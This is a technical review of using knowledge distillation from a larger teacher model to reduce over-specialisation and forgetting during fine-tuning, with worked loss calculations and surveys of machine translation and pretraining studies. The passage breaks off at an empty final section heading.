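# Knowledge distillation from a large teacher as protection against over-specialisation in fine-tuned small models

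## How fine-tuning narrows a model and how a teacher might prevent it

In knowledge distillation, one model, the student, learns to reproduce the output probabilities of another, usually much larger model, the teacher. Engineers use distillation mainly for compression, since a small model that imitates a big one costs less to run and often beats the same small model trained from labelled examples alone. A small model fine-tuned on a single subject also tends to lose ability in others, and some researchers have proposed countering this by adding a penalty during fine-tuning that pulls the model's outputs toward those of a larger, more general model.

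Fine-tuning is further training of a model that has already learned from a large and varied body of data. A developer further adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its outputs) using a narrower set of examples, such as medical notes or contracts. This improves performance on that kind of material, called the training domain. If performance outside the domain falls at the same time, the model has over-specialised.

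In *OPDArena*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with about seven billion parameters, with one pass through a set of mathematics problems and their written solutions. Its average accuracy on five mathematics tests rose from 26.1% to 35.9%, but its average on seven tests of other abilities, including common sense, trivia and following instructions, fell from 49.8% to 45.3%.

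Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues gave an earlier account of how this happens, for image classification, in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022). They compared full fine-tuning with training only the network's last layer. On average across ten datasets, full fine-tuning was more accurate on images like the training images (85% against 83%) but less accurate on images from changed conditions (59% against 66%). They attribute this to fine-tuning changing how the network represents inputs like the training examples, while leaving its representation of other inputs mostly as it was. The last layer adapts to the changed representations and so works less well on the others.

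A small variant of their toy model illustrates this with numbers. Suppose a model computes v·(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂) and all three parameters start at 1, so its output is x₁ + x₂. Now fine-tune it, in small steps, on examples where x₂ is always 0 and the right answer is 2x₁. Training raises v and b₁ together until their product is 2, which puts each at about 1.41. It leaves b₂ at 1, because an input of 0 gives that parameter no gradient (no signal about which way to move). But v multiplies both terms, so the model's response to x₂ rises from 1 to about 1.41, even though x₂ was 0 in every training example.

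### The combined loss

*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gave distillation its name and its usual form, building on earlier compression work by Rich Caruana and collaborators. Hinton and colleagues observed that a classifier gives some probability to every wrong answer, and that these small probabilities are informative. A good image classifier that sees a BMW gives "garbage truck" a tiny probability, but a far larger one than it gives "carrot". The label "BMW" doesn't include this information. They therefore trained the small model on the large one's full set of probabilities, which they called soft targets, and found that it helped to add a loss term for the correct label.

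In the notation of Kannangara and Dutta (2026), in *Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?*, the combined loss for one example is

L = (1 − λ) · CE(y, p_S) + λ · KL(p_T ‖ p_S)

Here y is the correct label, p_S is the student's list of probabilities for the possible answers, and p_T is the teacher's list for the same input. CE is the cross-entropy, which for a single correct label is −ln of the student's probability on that label. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one list of probabilities is from another. It is the sum, over all answers, of the teacher's probability times ln(teacher's probability / student's probability), and it is zero only if the lists match. The weight λ runs from 0 (ordinary fine-tuning) to 1 (pure imitation of the teacher). For a language model, the answers are the tokens, or word pieces, in its vocabulary, and the trainer computes the loss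 at each position in the text.

Distillation also has a temperature setting, T. A model converts its raw scores, called logits, into probabilities with the softmax formula p_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T), where z_i is the logit for answer i. T is normally 1. Raising it flattens the probabilities, so a teacher that gives (0.70, 0.25, 0.05) at T = 1 gives about (0.54, 0.32, 0.14) at T = 2. Hinton and colleagues raised T because, when a teacher is very confident, most of its useful information is in probabilities so close to zero that they barely affect the loss. They used the same raised temperature for teacher and student in the imitation term and T = 1 in the label term. They also multiplied the imitation term by T² because its gradients shrink roughly as 1/T².

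KL is not symmetric. Forward KL, the version in the loss above, averages over the teacher's probabilities, so it gets large when the student gives almost no probability to an answer that is likely under the teacher. Reverse KL, KL(p_S ‖ p_T), averages over the student's probabilities and gets large when the student gives high probability to an answer that is unlikely under the teacher. Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation*, proved that a student at an optimum of forward KL spreads its probability more widely, on average, than its teacher does. Reverse KL usually has the opposite effect, though not when the teacher is too hard to imitate. They also showed that the two directions give nearly the same gradient when the student is already close to the teacher. The choice therefore matters most when a small student cannot match a much larger teacher, which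 is common when distillation is used defensively.

In an example with three classes, class 1 is the correct label. The student assigns the classes probabilities of (0.50, 0.30, 0.20), and the teacher assigns (0.70, 0.25, 0.05). The example uses λ = 0.5 and a temperature of 1.

- Cross-entropy: −ln 0.50 = 0.693
- Forward KL: 0.70 ln(0.70/0.50) + 0.25 ln(0.25/0.30) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.20) = 0.236 − 0.046 − 0.069 = 0.121
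- Reverse KL: 0.50 ln(0.50/0.70) + 0.30 ln(0.30/0.25) + 0.20 ln(0.20/0.05) = −0.168 + 0.055 + 0.277 = 0.164

With forward KL the combined loss is 0.5 · 0.693 + 0.5 · 0.121 = 0.407.

Training changes the student through the gradient of this loss with respect to its logits. At temperature 1, for both cross-entropy and forward KL, that gradient is the student's probabilities minus the target's. The label term gives (0.50 − 1, 0.30 − 0, 0.20 − 0) = (−0.50, 0.30, 0.20), and the teacher term gives (−0.20, 0.05, 0.15). Adding half of each gives (−0.35, 0.175, 0.175). Training will raise the logit with the negative entry.

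The student can instead be trained without the teacher term, using plain cross-entropy toward a target that is half label and half teacher: 0.5 · (1, 0, 0) + 0.5 · (0.70, 0.25, 0.05) = (0.85, 0.125, 0.025). Student minus target is again (−0.35, 0.175, 0.175). The two losses have different values, but the difference does not depend on the student, so training proceeds identically. *Do we need Label Regularization to Fine-tune Pre-trained Language Models?* (2022) states the general result: at temperature 1, distillation is cross-entropy training on labels "smoothed" by the teacher. At higher temperatures the match is no longer exact, because the label and teacher terms then use different versions of the student's probabilities.

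Reverse KL has no such fixed target. In the example, its gradient is about (−0.250, 0.006, 0.245). It is close to zero for class 2 and large for class 3, where the student's probability is four times the teacher's.

### Why a teacher might help, and why it might not

One reason to expect protection is that soft targets change the student's parameters less. In the example, the gradient has length 0.62 with the label alone and 0.43 with the blended target. Training on the label alone also keeps raising the probability of class 1 toward 1, which takes ever larger logits, whereas training on the blend stops at 0.85. If damage outside the domain grows with the distance that the parameters move, the blend should cause less of it. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation via Label Smoothing Regularization* (2019) interprets distillation in general this way, as a learned form of label smoothing, an older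 technique that takes some probability from the correct answer and spreads it evenly over the rest. On that view, even a teacher that gave every class the same probability would provide part of the benefit.

Another reason is that the teacher's probabilities contain information that the labels lack. The blended target above gives class 2 five times the probability of class 3, whereas uniform smoothing would give them equal probability. Hinton and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits by removing every 3 from the student's training images, so that the student could learn about 3s only from the small probabilities that the teacher gave to "3" on pictures of other digits. The student still recognised 877 of the 1,010 test 3s. After they corrected a single parameter that biased the student against 3s, it recognised 98.6% of them. They chose that correction by looking at test performance,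 which inflates the 98.6% figure but does not affect the 877.

Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) compared the two explanations in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*. They trained students on 10% of the training images in CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Training on labels alone gave 35.4% accuracy. Smoothing the labels evenly across classes added 0.4 points, and distillation added 25.5. With the full training set, the gains were 0.5 and 2.1 points. Softer labels alone evidently do little here. However, the large gain came when the teacher had trained on ten times as many images as the student, and the test photographs were of the same kind as the training ones. The result shows that the teacher passes on knowledge, but not that distillation makes the student more robust on other kinds of input.

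Theory gives some reason to expect less protection from distillation. In *Two Mathematical Models of Knowledge Distillation*, Xie, Schmidt and Duchi (2026) proved for a family of simple statistical models that a student trained on the teacher's predictions reaches the same solution as one trained on labels. It gets there faster because the teacher's predictions remove the random variation of the labels from each update. However, their teacher learned from the same population of data as the student, so the theorem does not cover a general-purpose teacher that has also learned from other data.

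The main doubt is that the distillation loss compares student and teacher only on the inputs that the trainer feeds to both, while every update changes parameters that the student also uses for everything else. In the toy model, a perfect teacher would output 2x₁ + x₂, having learned the new task and kept the old response to x₂. But x₂ is 0 in the training examples, so the teacher's output there equals the label, 2x₁. The distillation term therefore adds nothing, and the student's response to x₂ drifts to 1.41 as before. A more conservative teacher that pulled the training target down from 2x₁ to 1.5x₁ would limit the drift to 1.22, but only because the student would learn just half of the new task.

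Large models show signs of the same problem. Thinking Machines, an AI company, reports in *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) that in its experiments even a model with plenty of spare parameters changed its behaviour outside the context of its training data. Xu and colleagues tracked how far a model's predictions moved during training and found that movement on the seven other tests was more consistently associated with forgetting than movement on mathematics. They suspect that a larger teacher can make this worse because it differs from the student in many habits besides mathematics, and training the student to match those habits on mathematical text may shift its predictions on unrelated text. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) reports that when the teacher descends from a different base model than the student, distillation shrinks the gap between them on the training material without bringing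 them into broader agreement.

Sharing parameters can also help, since it let the digit student learn to recognise 3s without seeing one. Experiments would have to show whether the useful knowledge spreads further than the damage, and the answer may depend on how much the outside domain differs from the training text. A 3 resembles an 8 much more than trivia resembles algebra. A trainer can also compute the distillation loss on general text instead of task text, which addresses the objection directly but takes more computation.

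### Who writes the training text

Language models complicate matters, because somebody or something has to write the answers on which the student trains. Four procedures recur in the literature.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on fixed example answers, never on its own writing. At each position in an answer, the trainer gives the model the prompt and the answer so far, then adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the answer's next token. Zucchet and Linderman point out that SFT is already a kind of distillation, because the examples are samples from an implicit teacher and minimising cross-entropy on them amounts to minimising forward KL toward that teacher.

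Off-policy distillation also uses fixed text, usually answers that the teacher wrote beforehand. The student reads each answer, and at every position the trainer compares the student's whole list of next-token probabilities with the teacher's instead of looking at one correct token. ("Policy" is the term in reinforcement learning for whatever chooses the outputs. Here the teacher chose them.)

In on-policy distillation, the student answers a prompt, the teacher gives its own probabilities for each next token in that answer, and the trainer adjusts the student to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's. The student then writes new answers and the cycle repeats. A student trained only on the teacher's answers can make an early mistake, reach a situation it never trained on, and go further wrong from there. Thinking Machines compares training on the teacher's text to watching a chess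 grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions a novice gets into, and on-policy distillation to having a strong player grade each of the novice's own moves.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) needs no teacher. The model writes several answers to a problem, a program checks which are correct, and training makes answers that score above the group average more likely and the others less likely. In the version that Xu and colleagues used, every token in an answer receives the same credit, so a correct first step in a wrong solution is treated the same as the mistake that made the solution wrong.

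Practitioners usually pair on-policy distillation with reverse KL and off-policy distillation with forward KL. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) explain in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* that these are separate choices. Choosing on-policy or off-policy determines the text on which the models are compared, and the KL direction determines how their probabilities on that text are compared. All four combinations are possible if the trainer has the teacher's full probabilities.

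### What to measure, and against what

Papers on this subject often report a single figure for "out-of-distribution" performance, meaning accuracy on data unlike the training data. Kannangara and Dutta define it as the share of correct answers on examples from a shifted distribution. This definition is sound, but it covers at least three different things.

Retention is a model's accuracy on its earlier abilities after fine-tuning minus its accuracy on them before. The Qwen model's drop of 4.5 points is therefore a retention of −4.5 points.

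Accuracy in an unseen domain measures how well a model performs the new task on data from a domain it was not trained on. In *ShiftKD*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2023) use the term diversity shift for cases where test inputs have features that never occurred in training, as when a classifier trained on photographs is tested on cartoons.

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the answer in the training data but not elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues give the example of handwritten digits coloured red or green, where colour correlates with the label in training and the correlation is reversed in the test. They call this correlation shift. The test images look like the training images, but a model that learned colour instead of shape fails on them.

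A teacher may be able to preserve a student's old abilities just by holding it near its starting point, but this does not protect against shortcuts in a task the student could not do before fine-tuning. To prevent those, the teacher's own predictions have to be free of the shortcut. Kannangara and Dutta argue that they often are not, since a teacher may resist the misleading cue on some examples and follow it on others, and ordinary distillation copies both behaviours.

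A fair test of the remedy compares the distilled student with three baselines: the untuned student, to see whether anything was lost; the student fine-tuned on the same examples without a teacher, to see whether the teacher made a difference; and the teacher itself, to see whether it had any ability to pass on. Suppose a distilled Qwen2.5-7B scored 47% on the seven general tests. That would be better than the 45.3% from plain fine-tuning but worse than the untuned model's 49.8%, so distillation would have reduced the loss without eliminating it. A paper that reported only one of those two baselines would mislead.

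The test must also report the gain on the training domain, because a student that learns little may also forget little. The runs being compared also need matching training settings. Piskorz and colleagues distilled eight-billion-parameter Llama models into one-billion-parameter students at two learning rates (the size of each parameter update). At the lower rate, the average score on seven outside tests changed by at most 1.3 points. At a rate five times higher, it fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points. Whether the teacher or the student had written the text mattered much less than the learning rate. A badly chosen learning rate for the plain fine-tuned baseline could therefore make almost any teacher look protective.

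Published work does not always include these baselines. Kannangara and Dutta's main results compare six distillation recipes with one another but not with a student trained on labels alone. The comparison can rank the recipes, but it does not show whether any of them beats fine-tuning without a teacher.

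## Machine translation: adapting to one subject without losing general text

Researchers first tested this remedy at length in machine translation. A developer typically trains a system on millions of general sentence pairs from news, parliamentary debates and web pages, then fine-tunes it on a much smaller set from one subject, such as medicine or law. Its translations improve on that subject but get worse on other text. Thompson, Gwinnup and colleagues (2019), in *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting During Domain Adaptation of Neural Machine Translation*, interpret this as catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities during later training. Mixing the general text back in would help, but whoever adapts the system may no longer have that text. They can instead use the general system as the teacher. Speech researchers had tried something similar in 2013 to adapt a recogniser to one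 speaker, as had Li and Hoiem in 2016 for image classifiers.

The studies below mostly score translations with BLEU, which measures how many words and short phrases a translation shares with a human one, on a scale from 0 to 100. Scores depend heavily on the languages and the test set, so they can be compared only within a study.

### Word-level and sequence-level distillation

Kim and Rush introduced two forms of distillation for translation in 2016. Both are still standard, according to *KD4MT*, a survey of 105 papers by de Gibert, Attieh and colleagues (2026).

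Word-level distillation is off-policy distillation on human translations. The trainer compares the two models' probabilities for each next word, normally with forward KL. In sequence-level distillation, the teacher translates each source sentence in full, usually with beam search, which extends several promising partial translations in parallel and keeps the most probable. The student then trains on the teacher's translations as if they were correct, which amounts to SFT on the teacher's output.

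Sequence-level distillation gives the student less information about each word than word-level distillation does. If a teacher gives "doctor" a probability of 0.60 and "physician" 0.35, word-level distillation passes on both numbers, while a sequence-level student is usually trained only on "doctor". But word-level distillation requires access to the teacher's probabilities and, in its standard form, a shared vocabulary. Sequence-level distillation needs only the teacher's text, so it works even with a commercial system that returns nothing else, though generating the translations takes more computation.

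### Fine-tuning beside a frozen copy

Dakwale and Monz (2017), in *Fine-Tuning for Neural Machine Translation with Limited Degradation*, trained an English–German system on about four million general sentence pairs, then adapted it separately to TED talks (about 170,000 pairs) and medical guidelines (about 200,000). The teacher was a frozen copy of the general system. They recorded its probabilities on the new domain's text and fine-tuned the student with the combined loss, setting λ to 0.9 and the temperature to 2. They tested general ability on news articles.

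Plain fine-tuning on the medical text raised the medical score from 13.5 to 22.6 and cut the news score from 18.5 to 4.5. Fine-tuning with the teacher gave almost the same medical score, 22.5, and a news score of 13.3, reducing the loss on news from 14.0 points to 5.3. In fine-tuning on TED talks, which resemble the general text more, the teacher reduced the loss on news from 5.9 points to 2.0, and the score on talks was slightly higher than with plain fine-tuning.

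Dakwale and Monz also tried keeping both the general and the fine-tuned systems and averaging their predictions. On talks, this worked as well as distillation, but it scored only 19.4 on medical text and took about twice as long to translate. Another variant gave the student separate output layers for general and medical text. It kept more of its quality on general text (14.7 on news), but it can be used only when the kind of text is known. Retraining from scratch on all the data kept even more, scoring 17.6 on news, but reached only 20.8 on medical text.

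The comparison with plain fine-tuning has a weakness, because some of the protection may come from smaller steps, which Piskorz and colleagues found to matter a great deal in language models. With λ at 0.9, the human translations have a tenth of their usual weight in the loss. The student also starts out identical to its teacher, so at first the teacher term contributes almost no gradient, and the first updates are roughly a tenth of the size of those in plain fine-tuning. The steps in plain fine-tuning do seem to have been too large, since after one pass through the medical data the model scored 12.3 on medical text, lower than before fine-tuning.

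Khayrallah, Thompson and colleagues (2018), in *Regularized Training Objective for Continued Training for Domain Adaptation*, used nearly the same loss for a different purpose, to improve translation in the new domain. They reasoned that fine-tuning erases general knowledge that is useful there too. Their penalty is the cross-entropy between the frozen general model's probabilities and the student's, which has the same gradient as forward KL. They weighted it by 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1, whichever worked best on held-out text from the new domain. In full-data experiments on medicine leaflets and TED talks, in both directions between German and English, training with the penalty scored 0 to 1.5 points higher than plain fine-tuning.

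They measured performance on general text for German to English. The general system scored 33.8 on news, and plain fine-tuning on medicine leaflets reduced that to 23.6. The best weight for medicine, 0.01, gave 24.1 on news, so it prevented almost none of the loss. The highest weight they tried, 0.1, gave 27.0 on news and lowered the medical score from 48.5 to 48.1. News scores were still rising with the weight at that point.

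Khayrallah and colleagues also trained a medical system from random starting parameters, so that the penalty was its only source of general knowledge. For German to English, the medical score rose from 43.2 without the penalty to 45.5 with it. The student had no earlier state for the penalty to hold it near, so it must have learned something useful from the teacher. The same test on talks showed no benefit for German to English (31.4 without the penalty, 31.2 with it).

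### What retention costs in the new domain

Gu, Feng and Xie (2021), in *Pruning-then-Expanding Model for Domain Adaptation of Neural Machine Translation*, tested Dakwale and Monz's loss as a baseline for their own method. They used Transformers, the type of network on which today's language models are built, and chose one learning rate for all systems after trying a range. They also kept the human translations at full weight in the loss, which weakens the objection about step size. Each cell in the table gives the score in the new domain, then the score on news.

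| Study and new domain | General system | Plain fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dakwale and Monz, medical | 13.5 / 18.5 | 22.6 / 4.5 | 22.5 / 13.3 |
| Dakwale and Monz, talks | 19.5 / 18.5 | 21.9 / 12.7 | 22.2 / 16.6 |
| Khayrallah and colleagues, medical, weight 0.1 | 30.8 / 33.8 | 48.5 / 23.6 | 48.1 / 27.0 |
| Khayrallah and colleagues, talks, weight 0.1 | 29.8 / 33.8 | 36.4 / 30.6 | 36.7 / 31.6 |
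| Gu and colleagues, academic theses (Chinese–English) | 10.0 / 23.3 | 17.1 / 13.8 | 13.9 / 18.4 |
| Gu and colleagues, biomedical (English–French) | 25.3 / 33.1 | 33.2 / 14.0 | 28.1 / 26.6 |
| Gu and colleagues, spoken language (English–German) | 29.5 / 26.2 | 32.6 / 23.4 | 32.1 / 25.4 |

The teacher reduced forgetting in every row but never eliminated it. The amount of new-domain gain the student gave up varied much more. On spoken language, which is close to the general text, the student kept most of its gain, but on biomedical text it gained 2.8 points where plain fine-tuning gained 8.0. The biomedical result resembles the conservative teacher in the toy model, which limits drift by stopping the student from fully learning the new task. If the new domain and news count equally, the student with a teacher beat plain fine-tuning in all three experiments, but on theses and biomedical text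 the general system without fine-tuning beat both.

Elastic weight consolidation, a penalty that uses no teacher, did about as well as distillation or better. The method, which Gu and colleagues took from Thompson and colleagues, estimates how important each parameter is to general translation and penalises changes to the important ones. It scored 32.2 on biomedical text and 25.3 on news, so it kept most of the biomedical gain but scored about one point lower on news than distillation. Both penalties had a weight of 1, but the weights are not on the same scale, and a lower weight might have moved distillation toward the same balance. Sequence-level distillation, in which the general system translated the biomedical sentences and the student trained on those translations along with the human ones, did worse, scoring 27.9 on biomedical text and 20.4 on news.

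Their own method produced more encouraging evidence for distillation. They removed the 30% of the general system's parameters with the smallest values, which lowered its news score on Chinese–English from 23.3 to 20.7. They then trained the reduced system, the student, to match the intact system's word probabilities on the thesis text, without using the human translations in the loss. The news score rose to 23.5, although the student had seen only theses during this training. So a teacher can restore general ability through specialised text, at least when distillation is the only loss. When they removed parameters at random instead, the score fell to 12.5 and distillation raised it only to 14.7.

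To adapt the system, Gu and colleagues then froze the repaired parameters, replaced the removed ones with new ones, and trained only the new ones on human translations of theses. The adapted system scored 17.0 on theses, close to plain fine-tuning, and stayed at 23.5 on news. Freezing prevents forgetting at that stage, and the method again requires knowing which kind of text is being translated.

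### Domains that the system never saw

Retention concerns text that the general system could already translate, whereas *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation* (Müller, Rios and Sennrich, 2019) tested whether distillation helps with unfamiliar text. They trained a German–English system from scratch on 1.1 million medical sentence pairs and tested it on software text, the Koran, law and film subtitles. It scored 61.5 on medical text and averaged 11.7 on the others. It often produced fluent English unrelated to the source. For example, it translated a German sentence meaning "But be subtle about it" as a statement about drug levels in patients with renal impairment.

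The student had the same architecture as this system, started from its parameters and trained on its translations of the medical text. In a manual check of 100 sentences per domain, such invented translations made up 35% of the original system's output outside medicine and 33% of the student's. The difference is about eight sentences across four domains, judged by one person, so there is little sign of an effect. A larger improvement would have been surprising, because the teacher had learned from the same medical text and had no extra training on software or scripture. A rival technique, training a system to reconstruct the source sentence from its own translation, reduced the share to 29%.

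### Larger teachers

In all the adaptation experiments so far, the teacher was the student's own general version or an equal-sized copy, as in later work on language models. These experiments therefore test the distillation loss, but not whether a larger, more knowledgeable teacher protects better. Khayrallah and colleagues pointed out that their penalty would work with a much larger general model that shared the student's vocabulary, but they did not try one.

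Gordon and Duh (2020), in *Distill, Adapt, Distill*, used sequence-level distillation with larger teachers. They translated German, Russian and Chinese into English, using one general collection of text and two narrow ones, patents and TED talks, for each language. The teachers had 12 layers, and the students had six layers of the same width, six narrower layers, or two narrower layers.

Gordon and Duh compared nine ways of combining distillation with fine-tuning, and the best recipe in most settings distilled twice. A large general teacher first translates the general text, and the student trains on the result. The developer then fine-tunes both models on the narrow domain, training the student on the adapted teacher's translations of the domain text. For the smallest student on German talks, training on the talks alone scored 25.8, and starting from a general system of the same size scored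 31.5. Distilling the general text first raised the score to 32.3, and distilling a second time raised it to 33.1. Most of the improvement came from general training, and the second distillation typically added up to two points. Gordon and Duh chose between variants of a student using the same development sets on which they report results, which may exaggerate gains of that size.

Gordon and Duh tested their students on general text before fine-tuning them on the narrow domain but not afterwards, so the study does not measure how much general ability the students retained. They concluded that an adapted teacher may have learned a great deal about general language but cannot pass it on just by translating a small collection of domain text, and that small students need to train on general data directly.

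### Several specialists and one student

Some developers build a single system for several subjects by distilling a specialist teacher for each subject into it. Currey, Mathur and Dinu (2020) did this in *Distilling Multiple Domains for Neural Machine Translation*, with teachers of about 100 million parameters and a student of about 60 million. For German to English, the student averaged 50.0 across four subjects, against 48.9 for the best system without teachers. For English to French, it gained only 0.2 points. The French teachers averaged 37.1, worse than the 38.6 of an ordinary system trained on all the data, apparently because the training and test text for some subjects did not match. The student was trained from scratch on every subject, so it had no earlier ability to lose.

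*Building a Multi-domain Neural Machine Translation Model using Knowledge Distillation* (Mghabbar and Ratnamogan, 2020) started from a general English–French system and tested it on general text before and after fine-tuning. The system's score on general text fell from 38.0 to 34.9 after fine-tuning on legal, medical, software and religious text together, without teachers. Word-level distillation from four specialist teachers reduced it to 34.0 with λ at 0.7 and to 29.4 with λ at 1 (pure distillation), though pure distillation gave the best or joint-best scores in all four subjects. With only two or three subjects, a λ of 0.7 retained slightly more general quality than fine-tuning without teachers. The specialists had already lost some of their ability to translate general text, and the one for religious text scored just 25.4 on the general test, so imitating them would not teach a student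 to preserve that ability.

### The field in 2026

In almost half of the papers that de Gibert and colleagues reviewed, teacher and student have the same number of parameters. They conclude that translation researchers often use distillation to make training text more regular rather than to shrink a model. A teacher's translations vary less than human ones, which makes them easier to learn from. The survey also cites reports that distilled students can memorise more, hallucinate more, do worse on rare words and rely more on gender stereotypes. Rare words are a particular concern in medicine or law, where much of the vocabulary is specialised.

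De Gibert and colleagues call catastrophic forgetting the main challenge in domain adaptation and find that the distillation methods all try to separate general knowledge from domain knowledge. Those methods are hard to compare. Even the most popular dataset appears in only about a quarter of the papers, most papers rely on BLEU, and about 81% of the work translates into or out of English. Only 10 of the 105 papers present systems based on large language models, which researchers more often use to generate training text for smaller translators. De Gibert and colleagues propose a minimum standard for future experiments, with at least one well-resourced and one poorly resourced language pair, newer metrics beside BLEU, and tests for rare words, bias and invented content. The standard does not include a test on general text after adaptation.

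## Distilling on general text compared with distilling on task text

Most of the translation experiments used text from the new subject for the distillation loss. The loss therefore did not constrain the student on any other kind of input, as in the toy model, and Gordon and Duh concluded that small students need to train on general data directly. Researchers call the text used to compare teacher and student the transfer set. Choosing it involves a trade-off, because a teacher's predictions are most reliable on text like its own training data, which is usually general, while the student will be used on narrower text.

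### An early test on voice assistants

Peris, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Distillation Transfer Sets and their Impact on Downstream NLU Tasks*, measured this trade-off at Amazon in models that interpret voice assistant requests. Hinton and colleagues had recommended distilling on the teacher's original training text, and TinyBERT (2020) had distilled on general text first and then on task text.

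The models were small by today's standards, with 170 million parameters in the teacher and 17 million in each student. Each student trained on about 80 million examples from one of three transfer sets: general text only (Wikipedia and web pages), 70% general text and 30% voice requests, or voice requests only. The loss trained each student to match the teacher's internal representations and word probabilities, and to predict hidden words in the text. The researchers then fine-tuned every student on labelled requests for two tasks. The first was sorting requests into 26 categories, such as music or shopping, and the second was identifying what the user wanted and picking out names, dates and places.

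The students distilled on voice requests alone did best. They scored 0.47% to 0.55% higher on sorting than the student distilled on general text, depending on the language, while students distilled on the mixed transfer set scored 0.19% to 0.24% higher. On the other task, distilling on requests alone cut the error rate by 0.56% to 1.30%. Fine-tuning the teacher on the requests before distillation raised the sorting gain to between 0.69% and 0.79%, and also helped on the other task in three of the four languages tested. In French, Italian and Spanish, categories whose requests looked least like web text tended to gain most from task text. Peris and colleagues concluded that text from the target domain matters more than the quality of the teacher's predictions on it.

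That conclusion applies only to performance on the target task. The test requests came from the same source as the fine-tuning requests, so the study did not measure performance on shifted data. A separate test used rare requests, and the sorting gains there were about twice as large, but these were unusual examples of familiar material. The researchers did not test the students on general text, so the winning recipe could have substantially reduced their general ability without affecting any reported score.

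The study also does not isolate the teacher's contribution. Part of each student's loss was ordinary hidden-word prediction on the transfer set, and Gururangan and colleagues showed in 2020 that further training of this kind on task text helps even without a teacher. The student Amazon trained without a teacher learned only from general text.

### Distillation during pretraining

Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, applied the distillation loss to general text on a much larger scale. They used it in pretraining, when a language model first learns to predict the next token in a large body of varied text. Their loss is the combined loss from the first section, with the weight λ renamed α. An α of 0 is ordinary pretraining, and an α of 1 trains the model only to imitate the teacher.

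Lu and Liu trained 24 teachers, one for each combination of four sizes (0.7, 1.7, 3.8 and 8.0 billion parameters) and six training lengths (from 10 billion to 300 billion tokens). The main student had 1.7 billion parameters and trained on 50 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages that the teachers had also trained on. For each teacher, Lu and Liu tried six values of α from 0.2 to 1 and compared the results with a student that trained on the same text in the same order without a teacher.

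Lu and Liu measured performance mainly by perplexity, which indicates how badly a model predicts a text. It is the exponential of the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to each token that came next. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10. The in-domain measure used FineWeb-Edu pages that no model had trained on. The out-of-domain measure averaged the change in perplexity over 11 other collections, including computer code, mathematics, court cases, news and biomedical questions. They also reported average accuracy on 15 multiple-choice tests.

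The table gives changes relative to the student trained without a teacher, which had an in-domain perplexity of 12.2. Positive numbers are improvements. The accuracy figures are also relative, so a 4.3% gain on the baseline's average accuracy of 40.1% is about 1.7 percentage points.

| Teacher | In-domain perplexity | Out-of-domain perplexity | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7B, 10B tokens | −2.9% | −3.2% | −0.5% |
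| 0.7B, 50B tokens | −0.3% | +1.6% | +0.7% |
| 1.7B, 50B tokens | +1.0% | +3.5% | +1.5% |
| 1.7B, 300B tokens | +3.3% | +7.6% | +4.3% |
| 8.0B, 50B tokens | +3.9% | +7.3% | +3.2% |
| 8.0B, 100B tokens | +4.2% | +8.9% | +3.2% |
| 8.0B, 300B tokens | +4.0% | +7.2% | +2.8% |

Distillation helped more on out-of-domain text than on in-domain text. Across all 24 teachers, the largest out-of-domain gain was 8.9% and the largest in-domain gain was 4.3%. These figures are somewhat inflated because Lu and Liu picked the best α separately for each measure, based on the same scores they reported. With a single α for each teacher, the largest out-of-domain gain fell to 7.7%, while the largest in-domain gain was still 4.3%.

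### How α and the teacher's strength interact

The best α rose with the teacher's strength. In-domain, it was 0.2 for the 0.7B teacher and 0.8 for the 8.0B teacher, both trained on 50 billion tokens. At an α of 0.2, the token that actually came next keeps at least 80% of the probability in the blended target, so a poor teacher can shift the student only a little. With the same 0.7B teacher, pure imitation raised the student's in-domain perplexity by 21.8%, from 12.2 to about 14.8, almost the same as the teacher's own 14.9.

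Lu and Liu also grouped tokens by whether the baseline student, the teacher, or both had the correct token among their top ten predictions. The distilled student's perplexity improved by 30% to 40% where only the teacher did, and worsened by 55% to 65% where only the baseline did. They argue that keeping α below 1 is best because it limits this damage. The size of both effects is hard to interpret because grouping tokens this way would make almost any other model look better on the baseline's failures and worse on its successes, even a model trained without a teacher.

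The 0.7B teacher trained on 50 billion tokens was smaller than the student, had trained for no longer, and predicted all 12 collections of text worse than the baseline student did. At an α of 0.2, distilling from it still improved the student's out-of-domain perplexity by 1.6%, but made in-domain perplexity 0.3% worse.

The out-of-domain gain was uneven, though. It was 6.8% on one collection of code, 3.9% on another and 3.3% on a set of mathematics problems. Those three account for almost 80% of the total, and the other eight collections improved by about half a percent on average. The teacher did worse than the baseline student on the first code collection, with a perplexity of 30.6 against 20.8, so the gain can hardly have come from the teacher being better at code. More likely, the teacher made the student less confident in its mistakes, and confident mistakes raise perplexity sharply.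 In a smaller follow-up analysis, most of the students that improved did give less concentrated predictions than the baseline.

Lu and Liu argue that distillation does more than soften the targets in a general way, because its benefits were largest on the tokens that the baseline predicted least well. They compared this pattern with a formula for the expected effect of label smoothing, not with a student trained with it.

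Lu and Liu's results show that a weak teacher can be useful if α is low, but the teacher's strength still mattered. At 50 billion tokens, moving from the 0.7B teacher to the 8.0B teacher raised the out-of-domain gain from 1.6% to 7.3%, and the weakest teacher made every measure worse even at its best α. But when both teachers had 300 billion tokens of training, the 8.0B teacher produced a slightly worse student than the 1.7B teacher, except on in-domain perplexity. Lu and Liu suggest that a very strong, much larger teacher may be too different from the student for the student to imitate it well.

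### From pretraining to narrow fine-tuning

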